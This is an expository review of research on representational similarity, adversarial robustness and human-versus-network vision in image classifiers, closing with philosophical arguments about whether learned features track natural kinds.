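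$$\mathrm{CKA}(R,R')=\frac{\|R'^{\top}R\|_F^2}{\|R^{\top}R\|_F\;\|R'^{\top}R'\|_F}$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. One can get the same number by calculating how similar each pair of pictures is in the first network, doing the same for the second, and measuring how well the two lists of similarities match. CKA is 1 if the two arrangements differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a change of scale. It is a global measure because every pair of pictures contributes, including pairs that are far apart.

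A local measure looks only at each picture's nearest neighbours. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, find the k nearest neighbours of picture i in each network, written N_i(R) and N_i(R′), and calculate

$$\text{neighbour overlap}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|N_i(R)\cap N_i(R')|}{|N_i(R)\cup N_i(R')|}$$

For each of the N pictures, the fraction is the number of neighbours that appear on both lists divided by the number that appear on at least one. Here is an invented example with k = 3.

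| Picture | Nearest in network A | Nearest in network B | On both lists | On either list | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | egret, stork, crane | egret, stork, pelican | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Duck | goose, swan, grebe | swan, goose, grebe | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Sparrow | finch, wren, robin | finch, lark, thrush | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |

The average overlap is 0.57. If network B moved all the waterbirds much further from the land birds but kept the arrangement within each group, these lists and their overlap would stay the same. CKA would change, because it also depends on the distances between the groups.

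### Robust models and shared invariances

In *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* (2022), Haydn Jones and colleagues proposed a modified universality hypothesis. They argued that adversarial training limits the features a network can learn so strongly that robust models become similar regardless of architecture or random initialization.

Comparing networks on ordinary photographs can make them look more similar than they are, because many properties occur together in nature. Dogs have both fur and dog-shaped ears, so a network that used only the fur and one that used only the ears might represent the same pictures as similar. To separate such properties, Jones and colleagues used feature inversion, the method Ilyas and colleagues used to rebuild training images. If a network uses only fur, a picture rebuilt from its representation should contain the fur but not the ears, and a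 network that relies on ears should give that picture a different representation. Klabunde and colleagues report that Jones's robust ImageNet networks were highly similar in both their representations and the image features they used, while the standard ones were not.

In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) measured how far two networks share invariances, which are changes to the input that leave a network's representation the same. They used feature inversion, starting from random pixels, to generate images that a reference network represents almost the same way as real photographs. They then passed the photographs and the generated images through a second network and used CKA to measure how similar its two sets of representations were. A high score means that the second network also represents the generated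 images much like the photographs. Each pair of networks has two scores, because either network can be the reference.

The table shows their results for pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For the last column, they also designed the search to push the second network's representations as far apart as possible.

| Pair | CKA on photographs | Shared invariance | Shared invariance, worst case |
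|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard models | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 | 0.085 and 0.064 |
| Two robust models | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 | 0.096 and 0.078 |
| One of each | 0.536 | 0.405 and 0.509 | 0.054 and 0.070 |

The two standard models had the same architecture, data and objective, and they arranged ordinary photographs almost identically. They still differed a lot on images that one of them treated as equivalent, so a high CKA on photographs doesn't show that two networks use the same features. The two robust models scored about 0.94 on both measures, which supports Jones's idea. But the worst-case scores for robust models were also close to zero, so even they ignore different things in some possible images, although these images can be far from any real photograph.

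### The 2025 re-test

Jones and colleagues had relied heavily on CKA and used only ImageNet. Klabunde and colleagues repeated the comparison with four similarity measures and three datasets. They trained networks with Euclidean budgets from 0 to 3 on ImageNet and a 100-category subset, and from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10. They compared only networks with the same budget and training data, using up to seven convolutional architectures per dataset.

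On ImageNet, all four similarity measures increased with the budget, so the earlier result did not depend on CKA. On the ImageNet subset and CIFAR-10, ordinary pictures showed no consistent trend, and only neighbour overlap correlated significantly with robustness. The networks trained on the subset were already fairly similar, but those trained on CIFAR-10 were not. Uneven training may explain some of the CIFAR-10 result, because accuracy at the largest budget ranged from 57% to 86% across architectures. When Klabunde and colleagues used pictures rebuilt by feature inversion, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets. Adversarial training thus seems to make networks use more similar image features in general, but it doesn't always make their representations of ordinary pictures more similar.

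Klabunde and colleagues also measured how often two networks gave the same answer. On average, agreement on ordinary pictures decreased as ε increased, though it should have increased if robust models were universal.

Lower accuracy probably explains part of the decrease in agreement. The standard ResNet-50 classified about 76% of ImageNet pictures correctly, and the most robust one about 63%. If two networks make mistakes independently, both are right on 58% of pictures when each is 76% accurate, but on only 40% when each is 63% accurate. Klabunde and colleagues found that the networks agreed much less than their accuracies allowed, but also that agreement rose relative to the range possible at each accuracy. The decrease is therefore good evidence that robust models are not interchangeable, but weaker evidence that they become less alike.

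Networks with such similar representations disagree surprisingly often. Klabunde and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that the representations are similar only for pictures the networks agree on. In the most robust ImageNet networks, the three global similarity measures were higher for pictures on which the networks disagreed. Neighbour overlap was lower for those pictures, but by less than one neighbour out of ten.

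The last layer mattered more. Klabunde and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe in each of the most robust ImageNet networks. The probes were less accurate than the original last layers, but their predictions agreed with each other more often, and even more often than those of standard models. The main exceptions were pairs that included ResNet-18, whose probe performed poorly. The original last layers had trained while the features below them were still changing, which may have led them to different solutions. Chance has less effect on a probe because its training has essentially one best solution.

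Features can therefore be more universal than the decisions that networks base on them. Two networks that give different labels to a picture of a heron may have similar features for the bill and legs but weight them differently.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

All these networks learned from labelled photographs, often the same ones. Comparing an image network with a language model removes much of that overlap. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks of many kinds are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, a photograph of a heron and a sentence about it are two shadows of the same bird. Huh and colleagues argue that few representations work well for many tasks at once, so the more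 tasks a network learns, the fewer representations can work for all of them.

Huh and colleagues compared vision networks with language models by giving each picture to a vision network and its caption to a language model. They tested whether pictures that the vision network placed close together, such as a heron and an egret, had captions that the language model also placed close together. More capable language models matched the vision networks better, but the best score for shared nearest neighbours was only about 0.16 out of 1. At that score, the two networks shared, on average, fewer than two of each item's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

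Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why large networks can look more similar than they are. First, the similarity score CKA doesn't fall to 0 for unrelated representations when there are many features and few pictures. Two tables of random noise have a CKA of about 0.5 when they have as many features as pictures, and about 0.9 when they have eight times as many. The effect is smaller for real representations, which vary in fewer independent directions, but wider networks still get higher scores by chance. Second, researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so their best match is more likely to be high by chance.

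To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture and recalculated the final score each time, including the choice of the best layers. They took as a threshold τ the score that shuffled data exceeded only about 5% of the time, and rescaled the real score s:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17, while a perfect score stays at 1.

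They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language networks, using 1,024 captioned pictures. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision networks.

| Measure | Type | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | Global | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Global | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | Local | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

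Procrustes distance measures how closely one arrangement can be rotated onto the other. The global trends mostly disappeared after the correction, while the local trend hardly changed. Chance has little effect on shared neighbours, because unrelated networks of any width would share only about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours at this sample size. A version of CKA that depends mainly on short distances showed no agreement after the correction. The networks therefore increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those items are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

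Agreement on which images are neighbours may be enough to show that networks have learned the same natural kinds. Networks that group herons with other herons have found the same category, even if they place herons at different distances from trucks.

The surviving agreement could come from people's shared concepts rather than from the structure of the world. People chose what to mention in the captions, and the language models learned from text written by other people with similar concepts. CLIP, one of the vision networks, was also trained on captions, so its agreement with language models is weaker evidence than the agreement of DINOv2, which was trained without them. Shuffling can't rule out this influence, because it tests only whether the pictures and captions are related at all.

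Shuffling also can't remove similarity that exists before training. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models on reasoning problems and found an average CKA of 0.864 between networks with random weights, but only 0.612 between trained ones. Untrained networks can score highly because they tend to give similar inputs similar representations, whatever their weights. The trained models were more alike on problems that most failed (0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830), although the pattern was reversed for mathematics. These figures may not apply to image networks, but they show why a high score between trained networks should be compared with the score between untrained ones.

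### Shared weaknesses

A perturbation computed for one network often misleads another, probably because both use some of the same fragile patterns. In support of this explanation, Ilyas and colleagues found in their relabelling experiments that the architectures that learned most from a ResNet-50's perturbations also tended to be misled by them most often. Nakkiran's perturbations are exceptions, because he designed them to mislead only one network.

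Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, measured how similar networks are by how often images perturbed to mislead one network also misled another. They compared 69 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 79% and 83%, using a perturbation budget of 8/255. They also trained several versions of a ResNet-50 and of ViT-S, a small vision transformer, which compares patches of a picture instead of relying on local filters. Their scores are logarithms, which the table converts to the percentage of perturbed images that misled the other network.

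| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 69% | 67% |
| Settings such as the learning rate | 57% | 68% |
| Training method, such as the use of labels or altered images | 26% | 31% |

Across the 69 classifiers, which also differed in architecture, the figure was only about 15%. The broad type of architecture affected it most, and the design of the first layer also mattered. All 69 networks were trained on ImageNet, so shared data alone can't explain the high figures in the table's first row. Many fragile features must depend on the architecture and training method, which makes them look more like artefacts than properties of the things in the pictures. But a low percentage doesn't prove that two networks share no fragile features, because a perturbation may combine shared patterns with others that affect only one network.

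Networks that differ in these weaknesses evidently also make somewhat different mistakes on unperturbed pictures. When Hwang and colleagues averaged the outputs of two networks, the combination tended to reduce errors more when the two were less similar by this measure (a correlation of −0.32).

Robust models have fewer weaknesses than standard models, but their remaining weaknesses may be more alike. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) mapped which pixel values most affected the loss in four standard ImageNet classifiers and four robust ones with the same architectures. Maps from two standard models, or from a standard and a robust model, had almost nothing in common. Maps from robust models consistently resembled one another, even across architectures, and the sensitive regions tended to lie on the objects in the picture. This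 fits the earlier evidence that more stable networks tend to be sensitive along object outlines.

The overlap had a modest effect on cross-model attack success. At a budget of 4/255, perturbations computed for one robust model misled another on about 1 to 14% of pictures, depending on the pair. Perturbations computed for the model under attack succeeded on 14 to 42%. The maps show only where the networks are sensitive. Shared sensitive regions could be a sign that both networks have learned the right features, since two networks that rely on a heron's outline will be sensitive in the same places, but two networks could also use different properties of the same region.

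Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in systems that answer questions about pictures. Three robust versions of CLIP had similar sensitive regions, which overlapped little with those of the original CLIP. This is weaker evidence for universality, because all three versions started as CLIP and so were not trained independently.

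## Comparisons with human and animal vision

Comparing a network with a brain is a more independent test than comparing it with a second network trained on similar photographs. Brains learn from a moving, three-dimensional world without thousands of category labels, and their circuits differ from those of any network. They also generalise well. For example, someone who has only seen herons on lakes can usually recognise one in a museum or a sketch. If brains and networks develop the same features, those features are less likely to be accidents of network training.

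Most comparisons involve the ventral stream, a series of brain areas that people and monkeys use to recognise objects. In its last area, the inferior temporal cortex (IT), many neurons respond strongly to complex things such as faces or hands. Researchers typically show the same pictures to a network and to a person or monkey, then test how well a weighted sum of the network's features predicts the brain's responses. In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks that were better at recognising objects tended to predict IT responses better.

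### Dimensions that networks share with brains

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025), Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner investigated which parts of a network's representation produce this match. They divided each representation into dimensions, which are separate directions in which it varies from picture to picture. They measured how closely each dimension matched other networks and the brain activity of people who viewed photographs in an MRI scanner. Networks with different architectures and training tasks shared some dimensions, and these best matched the brain. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions hardly lowered its similarity to the brain.

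Such a small number may partly reflect the limits of MRI. Each measurement averages the activity of many neurons, so it captures broad distinctions, such as animals versus buildings, much better than fine ones. Networks and brains could share many subtler features that this method can't detect.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with 162 networks. Dimensions that recurred across networks were better than network-specific ones at predicting activity in macaque IT and people's judgements of which objects are similar. The recurring dimensions mostly separated categories of objects, and people found them easier to interpret. The network-specific dimensions were more related to low-level visual properties, but they contributed just as much to how each network arranged the pictures. A large part of a typical network's representation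 therefore has no close counterpart in other networks and is a poorer match for primate vision.

The training task also matters. In one family of networks, which included some trained on geometric tasks, few dimensions recurred in other networks. Networks trained on tasks about what a picture shows had more of these recurring dimensions than those trained on geometric tasks. Agreement between networks and brains may therefore depend on their shared need to recognise objects as well as on the structure of the images.

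### Pictures that only the network recognises

Visual systems that respond similarly to photographs can still differ greatly, as Nanda and colleagues found for pairs of networks. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues looked for such differences between networks and people. Metamers are physically different stimuli that produce the same response in a visual system. For example, a screen can reproduce the yellow of a lemon by mixing red and green light, because the mixture affects the eye's colour receptors in the same way as the light from the lemon.

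Feather and colleagues made metamers for a network by feature inversion, adjusting random noise until one layer's response to it matched that layer's response to a photograph. They then tested whether people could recognise the resulting images. In each experiment, 20 to 23 people sorted pictures into 16 categories.

Later layers can't recover information that an earlier layer has discarded. A metamer for one layer therefore also matches the photograph in every later layer and receives the same label. If the network discards only differences that don't affect human recognition, people should give the metamer that label too.

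People recognised metamers for early layers well, but their accuracy on metamers for the last layers fell almost to chance, which is about 6% with 16 categories. Many of these pictures looked like noise. Accuracy also fell for networks trained without labels and for networks trained on images with altered textures to make them rely more on shape. Three of the standard networks had ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark of how well networks predict brain responses, so a high score there doesn't show that a network discards the same information as a brain.

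Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognise, while training with random changes of the same size did not. But people still recognised ordinary photographs better. Among 25 robust models, a model's degree of robustness was only weakly correlated with how recognisable its metamers were (0.31), and the correlation could easily have arisen by chance. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified networks that were about equally robust. The one with a first stage modelled on the primary visual cortex had less recognisable metamers than the one that filtered out fine detail before reducing the resolution of its internal maps.

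Metamers show that a network can be too insensitive to some changes, because its answer stays the same although people no longer see the object. The same network can also be too sensitive to other changes, which is the fault that adversarial perturbations reveal. Adversarial training directly targets only this excess sensitivity, so the fact that it also makes metamers easier for people to recognize is good evidence that it makes features more human-like in a wider sense.

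When people could not recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either, so much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network rather than a general difference between machines and people. But metamers start as noise and can end up far from any natural photograph, so a network whose metamers people can't recognise could still have features that transfer well between collections of photographs.

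### Guessing what the network sees

An earlier study, *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019), suggested that people can often make sense of pictures like these. Zhou and Firestone ran eight online experiments with 200 to 400 people each. Most used abstract patterns that a program had evolved until a network confidently labelled them as objects, such as a yellow-orange blob labelled "bagel". In all but one experiment, participants guessed which label a machine had given. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% of participants matched the network more often than chance, and Zhou and Firestone concluded that people and networks can use some of the same features.

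Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers objected in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that this percentage doesn't measure how much people and networks agree. Someone who matched the network on only two of the 48 pictures counted as above chance, and by the same method about 45% of blindfolded people would appear to agree with the network. Dujmović and colleagues calculated average agreement instead.

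| Task | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns, network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns, network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static, eight to choose from | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 73.5% | 50% |
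| Altered three-dimensional objects | 59.6% | 50% |

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using simple cues to eliminate unlikely labels. One pattern contained a bright orange curve, and the network labelled it "volcano". Most random alternatives don't fit an orange curve, so "volcano" is easy to guess. They therefore offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, which do fit. Across ten such pictures, 100 people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, hardly more than the 25% expected by chance. When another 100 people chose between the network's label and three random ones, they chose the network's label 49.8% of the time.

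This shows that features sufficient for the network to choose one label from a thousand only narrowed down the possibilities for people. It doesn't rule out shared features, because the experimenters picked the alternatives to match the visible features of each pattern. Agreement among networks also doesn't guarantee agreement with people. Ten networks gave nearly unanimous labels to another set of patterns, but people chose those labels less often than chance when offered well-fitting alternatives.

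Most of these patterns are also very different from photographs with tiny changes. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous panda picture. They suggested that such changes may be too faint for human eyes, in which case failing to see them would reveal little about how the brain recognises objects.

### Perturbations that influence people

An attack on a network usually relies on its gradient, which nobody can compute for a brain. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) instead searched for perturbations that misled ten networks at once, hoping that these would affect people too. They added a first stage to each network that blurred pictures roughly as the eye does. The perturbations changed pixels by up to 32/255 of their range, which was visible, but someone with plenty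 of time could usually still recognise the object.

In the experiment, 38 people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns, and then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, the researchers flipped some perturbations upside down before adding them to the pictures, which kept their strength but almost eliminated their effect on networks.

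People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. Their error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than in the control (95% confidence interval), a difference of about 0.66 standard deviations. These figures come from the first experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which had the same numbers of participants and probably reports the same data.

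The perturbations could have caused part of that increase by covering useful parts of the object. When 50 other people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they still mislabelled 13.5% of the perturbed pictures and 8.9% of the controls. But Elsayed and colleagues also used pictures for which neither label was right, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog". Participants chose the target label more than half the time, so the perturbations must have added something that people associated with the target.

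Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much smaller perturbations, from 2/255 to 16/255, with no time limit. In their clearest experiment, 389 people saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side. For example, one copy of an omelette photograph might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People had to choose the more cat-like copy in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like copy in others. A general preference for the sharper or less distorted copy can't explain the results, because the correct choice changed with the question.

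At a perturbation size of 2/255, people chose the copy predicted by the networks 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network not used to make the perturbations selected that copy 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was tiny but statistically reliable, and it grew with the size of the perturbation. Two similar experiments, with 389 and 396 people, also found a small bias in the predicted direction.

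Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. They don't think similar architecture is the main reason, because perturbations from transformers also influenced people, and transformers are less like the visual cortex than convolutional networks are. When 396 people directly compared pictures perturbed by the two kinds of network, they preferred the transformer's pictures as examples of the target category. The transformer's perturbations followed edges in the photograph more closely, and participants tended to prefer pictures with more of this edge structure.

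These results support the claim by Ilyas and colleagues that some perturbations contain patterns that are really associated with the target category. It is hard to see why a fault in an artificial network would make an omelette look even slightly more cat-like to a person. However, the main experiments used perturbations computed on several networks together, which favours widely shared patterns over faults in a single network, so they can't show what proportion of ordinary perturbations affect people.

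### Using robust models to change what people see

Perturbations computed on robust models have much larger effects. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people pictures of animals for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine categories. The researchers had altered the pictures by a Euclidean distance of up to 30, using four ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how much adversarial training they had.

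With full-budget perturbations from a robust model, about 90% of people's answers didn't match the original animal. When the researchers targeted a particular new category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from the standard model had almost no effect, and mixing in part of a real photograph from the target category didn't work either. The disruption was about the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing doesn't explain it.

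Gaziv and colleagues argue that these results challenge the belief that human vision is stable under small changes. Random changes of the same size don't disturb recognition, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart on the same scale. But a budget of 30, spread evenly over a photograph, changes each value by about 20/255, which people can easily see. That budget is also enough to paste a small target object into the picture without using a network.

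Some of the altered pictures may therefore have shown parts of the new animal, a problem similar to the one Bartoldson and colleagues found with their perturbed horse. If so, people weren't wrong to report that animal. The experiment is more convincing as evidence about robust models, because only perturbations made with those models changed the picture in ways that people recognised as another animal. The match between people and robust models was still imperfect, since the perturbation had to be about twice as large to reduce people's accuracy as much as a similar robust model's.

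### Perturbing neurons in macaque cortex

People's answers don't reveal how stable the features inside the brain are. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, measured this at 21 recording sites in macaque IT. For each site, they wanted to know how far a perturbation could move its response r relative to its normal variation σ between photographs:

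$$\text{sensitivity}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\big|r(x)-r(x+\delta)\big|\Big]$$

Dividing by σ makes the responses of neurons, measured in spikes per second, comparable with those of network units. To search for the maximum, Guo and colleagues trained a copy of a robust ResNet-50 to predict the sites' responses and used it to compute perturbations. They showed the perturbed pictures to a monkey, recorded the responses, and used them to improve the copy before the next session. The perturbations became increasingly effective over six days.

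The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two robust models. The neurons are probably more sensitive than measured, because the researchers had full access to the networks but could attack the neurons only through an imperfect copy. By this measure, individual features in robust models seem at least as stable as those in a primate brain.

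The perturbations affected the neurons even at a budget of 1, which is less than it takes to change one pixel from black to white. People asked to spot these perturbations were right only 51% of the time. With a budget of about 4 on average, a picture from the category that a site responded to least could make it fire as strongly as pictures from the category it responded to most. With a budget of 10, the average response reached 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the categories that sites responded to most. The altered pictures usually didn't look like members of those categories.

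Describing such a neuron simply as a detector of faces or dogs is therefore risky. But an unstable neuron doesn't by itself make the animal's recognition unstable, because the brain can combine many neurons, and a perturbation designed for one may hardly affect the others. Guo and colleagues suggest that some unknown process may correct the errors, or that primate recognition is less stable than people think. Gaziv and colleagues' results partly support the second possibility, but only when much larger perturbations are allowed.

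The sample is small, and a recording site isn't an exact counterpart of a network unit because it can pick up several neurons. The result still weakens the idea that a useful visual feature must withstand every imperceptible change. Primates recognise objects in new surroundings very well, even though a well-chosen perturbation can substantially alter their individual neural responses.

### Training networks on human judgements

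If human-like features transfer better, making a network more human-like should improve its performance on new data. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, published in *Nature* in 2025. They started with data from people who were shown three pictures and picked the odd one out. Given a heron, a duck and a truck, most people would pick the truck. The researchers adjusted one network to imitate such choices, used it to produce millions of similar judgements about new pictures, and trained other networks on those judgements.

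The retrained networks matched people better on several tests of similarity, including a new one that covered both fine distinctions and broad ones, such as living versus non-living things. They also tended to do better at learning new categories from a few examples and at recognising objects after a distribution shift. The broad distinctions are especially interesting because Gröger and colleagues found that networks are much more alike in which pictures they place close together than in how far apart they place distant ones. Retraining on human judgements apparently added some of the large-scale organisation that ordinary training had left out.

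This is the most direct evidence that a network's similarity to people can improve transfer. But people also chose the categories in the transfer tests, so a network that organises pictures as people do has an advantage in learning those categories, whether or not they follow real divisions in the world.

### A shared observer

The same difficulty affects most of the evidence from human vision. People and macaques are both primates with similar eyes, so their agreement is much less independent than it seems. Cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor, and people decide what to photograph and how to label it. A network trained on such pictures might resemble human vision because it has learned about the world, or because human vision and interests shaped its data. Comparisons with animals that see more colours than people do could help to separate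 these explanations.

Human vision doesn't provide a single standard for judging networks. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) studied pictures near the boundaries between a network's categories, where people often differ in what they see, and reported that a limited amount of behavioural data was enough to align networks with those differences. On such pictures, a network could match one person's judgements better than another's without its features matching the structure of the world any better.

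Similarity to human vision is still some evidence that a feature is natural. Primates have to find food, avoid predators and recognise one another in changing conditions, so features that were useful in only one setting would have served them badly. However, this argument applies best to differences that mattered to primates and that they could see. It gives no reason to dismiss a feature that people lack, such as one that responds to feather texture too faint for the human eye. A fairer test is whether a network's groupings predict facts beyond those used to define them, such as which birds are closely related or what they eat.

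## Philosophical arguments about natural kinds

The question of whether learned features are natural kinds can be about the things in the pictures or about the networks. A feature might track a kind in the world, so that its value depends reliably on whether a picture shows a heron. Or the feature might itself be a kind, as a type of cell is for biologists, so that studying one curve detector teaches us about curve detectors in other networks.

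Either claim can be true without the other. Ten networks might all recognise herons reliably while each uses a different combination of units. Networks might also all develop the same type of unit for detecting the grid pattern left by a camera's image compression. That type of unit would be a useful kind for a science of networks, even though it doesn't track anything about birds.

### Goodman's riddle and Quine's answer

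In the 1950s, Nelson Goodman showed that past evidence alone can't tell us which groupings to use for prediction. Buckner (2020) retells his example in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future time t or blue after t. Every emerald found so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two generalisations predict different colours for emeralds after t.

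"Grue" may seem contrived because its definition mentions a time, but "green" would seem contrived for the same reason to people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before t or green after it). They would define "green" as grue before t and bleen afterwards. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because we are used to making predictions with it.

A network in training faces the same problem. Suppose a feature f is positive for waterbirds in every kind of picture, and define a second feature g by

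$$g(x)=\begin{cases}f(x)&\text{if }x\text{ is a photograph}\\-f(x)&\text{if }x\text{ is a drawing}\end{cases}$$

If a function f classifies images correctly, and g matches f on photographs but not on drawings, both fit a training set of photographs equally well. Testing on drawings would reveal g's errors, but some other function matches f on photographs and drawings and goes wrong on X-rays. No finite series of transfer tests can rule out every such function. Which function a network learns depends partly on its inductive biases.

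W. V. Quine answered Goodman in 1969 by appealing to evolution. Our ancestors were more likely to survive if they grouped things in ways that led to good predictions, so we have some reason to trust the similarities that strike us as natural. But if t is still in the future, green and grue have led to the same predictions throughout evolution, so natural selection can't have favoured either for predicting better. Selection could have favoured green for another reason, such as simplicity, since detecting green doesn't require knowing the date. A preference for simple functions could similarly lead a network to learn f instead of g.

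Quine also expected mature sciences to replace this inborn sense of similarity with whatever categories their best-confirmed theories use. Buckner points out that if image networks use features that people can't see, and these turn out to predict more, a follower of Quine has little reason to reject them for being unnatural to us. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that if networks develop the same concepts as people, this would suggest that people also acquire concepts by solving prediction problems, and not through an inborn ability to find natural kinds.

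### Property clusters and human interests

Richard Boyd explained the success of some groupings by their causes. On his view, a kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Herons tend to have long legs and sharp bills because they inherit them from common ancestors, and because a wading bird without them would catch fewer fish. No single property is essential, so a heron that loses a leg is still a heron. The mechanism also justifies predictions about herons nobody has examined, because the same causes apply to them, whereas no comparable mechanism would make emeralds turn blue at time t.

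Some labels that networks learn fit this account better than others. "Heron" fits well, but "waterbird" fits less well because ducks and herons are not close relatives. Life in the water has still given them some common properties. Hammers share a shape mainly because people make them for the same job.

By Boyd's standard, images from one camera may well form a kind, because the same sensor and software give them a shared noise pattern, colour cast and compression grid. A feature that responds to the grid would then track that kind. The water background in the bird example raises a similar problem, since water is a common philosophical example of a natural kind. A feature that responds to lakes may track water perfectly and still be spurious, because the label is about birds. The interesting claim is therefore that a feature tracks the kind named by the label, or at least a kind that the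 label depends on.

John Dupré argues that there are many equally real ways to classify the same things, and that our interests determine which we use. When he wrote about this in 1981, botanists placed garlic and onions in the same family as lilies, a grouping that isn't useful for cooking. Khalidi also accepts kinds that cut across one another but puts more weight on causes. Our interests may lead us to look for a kind, but they don't give its members common causes.

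On these views, whether a feature is natural depends partly on what someone wants to know. A bird expert wants a network to ignore compression traces, while an investigator trying to identify the camera wants it to use them. But this doesn't make every grouping natural, since emeralds will stay green even if someone is interested in classifying them as grue.

### Whether curve detectors are kinds

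Curve detectors are a good candidate for a natural kind in Boyd's sense. Their wiring and their place in the network recur together, and training on pictures full of curved outlines is a plausible common cause. The grouping also supports predictions, because finding a detector for one orientation is a reason to expect detectors for other orientations nearby.

The evidence is weaker for units that seem to detect more complex things. Freiesleben proposes two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must become active when the concept applies, and removing or altering it must change how the concept affects the network's predictions. He applies these conditions to *Network Dissection* (2017), in which David Bau and colleagues compared the image regions that activated a unit with regions that people had labelled, for example, "aeroplane". They scored each match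 by dividing the area of overlap by the total area covered by either region. Even the best examples scored only about 30%, and the threshold for counting a unit as a detector was 4%. In one ResNet, up to 37 units counted as aeroplane detectors.

In follow-up work, removing units lowered accuracy on the related category by only about 8% on average, though the drop was 50% for one category. Freiesleben takes this as evidence that the units don't represent the concepts. But if 37 units do similar jobs, removing a few of them should have little effect even if all of them contribute. He expects that removing all 37 would also do little harm. That result would be stronger evidence, but he cites no test of it.

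The results suggest that researchers should not assume that the natural kinds in neural networks are single units. A direction across many units, like those linear probes find, may be a better candidate. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) warns that the word "representation" is ambiguous, since it can refer either to the role a pattern of activity plays inside a network or to a relation between that pattern and something outside the network. Curve detectors could be kinds because of their role in networks, regardless of their relation to the world.

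### An argument from transfer and stability

The claim that learned features track kinds in the world needs a separate argument. One can set it out as follows:

1. Natural kinds support inference from known cases to new ones.
2. A feature that tracks a kind therefore transfers to new datasets and domains.
3. An imperceptible change to an image doesn't alter a difference in kind, so a feature that tracks a kind is also stable.
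4. Some learned features transfer and are stable.
5. Those features therefore track kinds.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if all four premises are true. The premises imply that features that track natural kinds pass both tests, but not that other features fail them. Passing can still be evidence that a feature tracks a natural kind, if features that do so pass more often than others.

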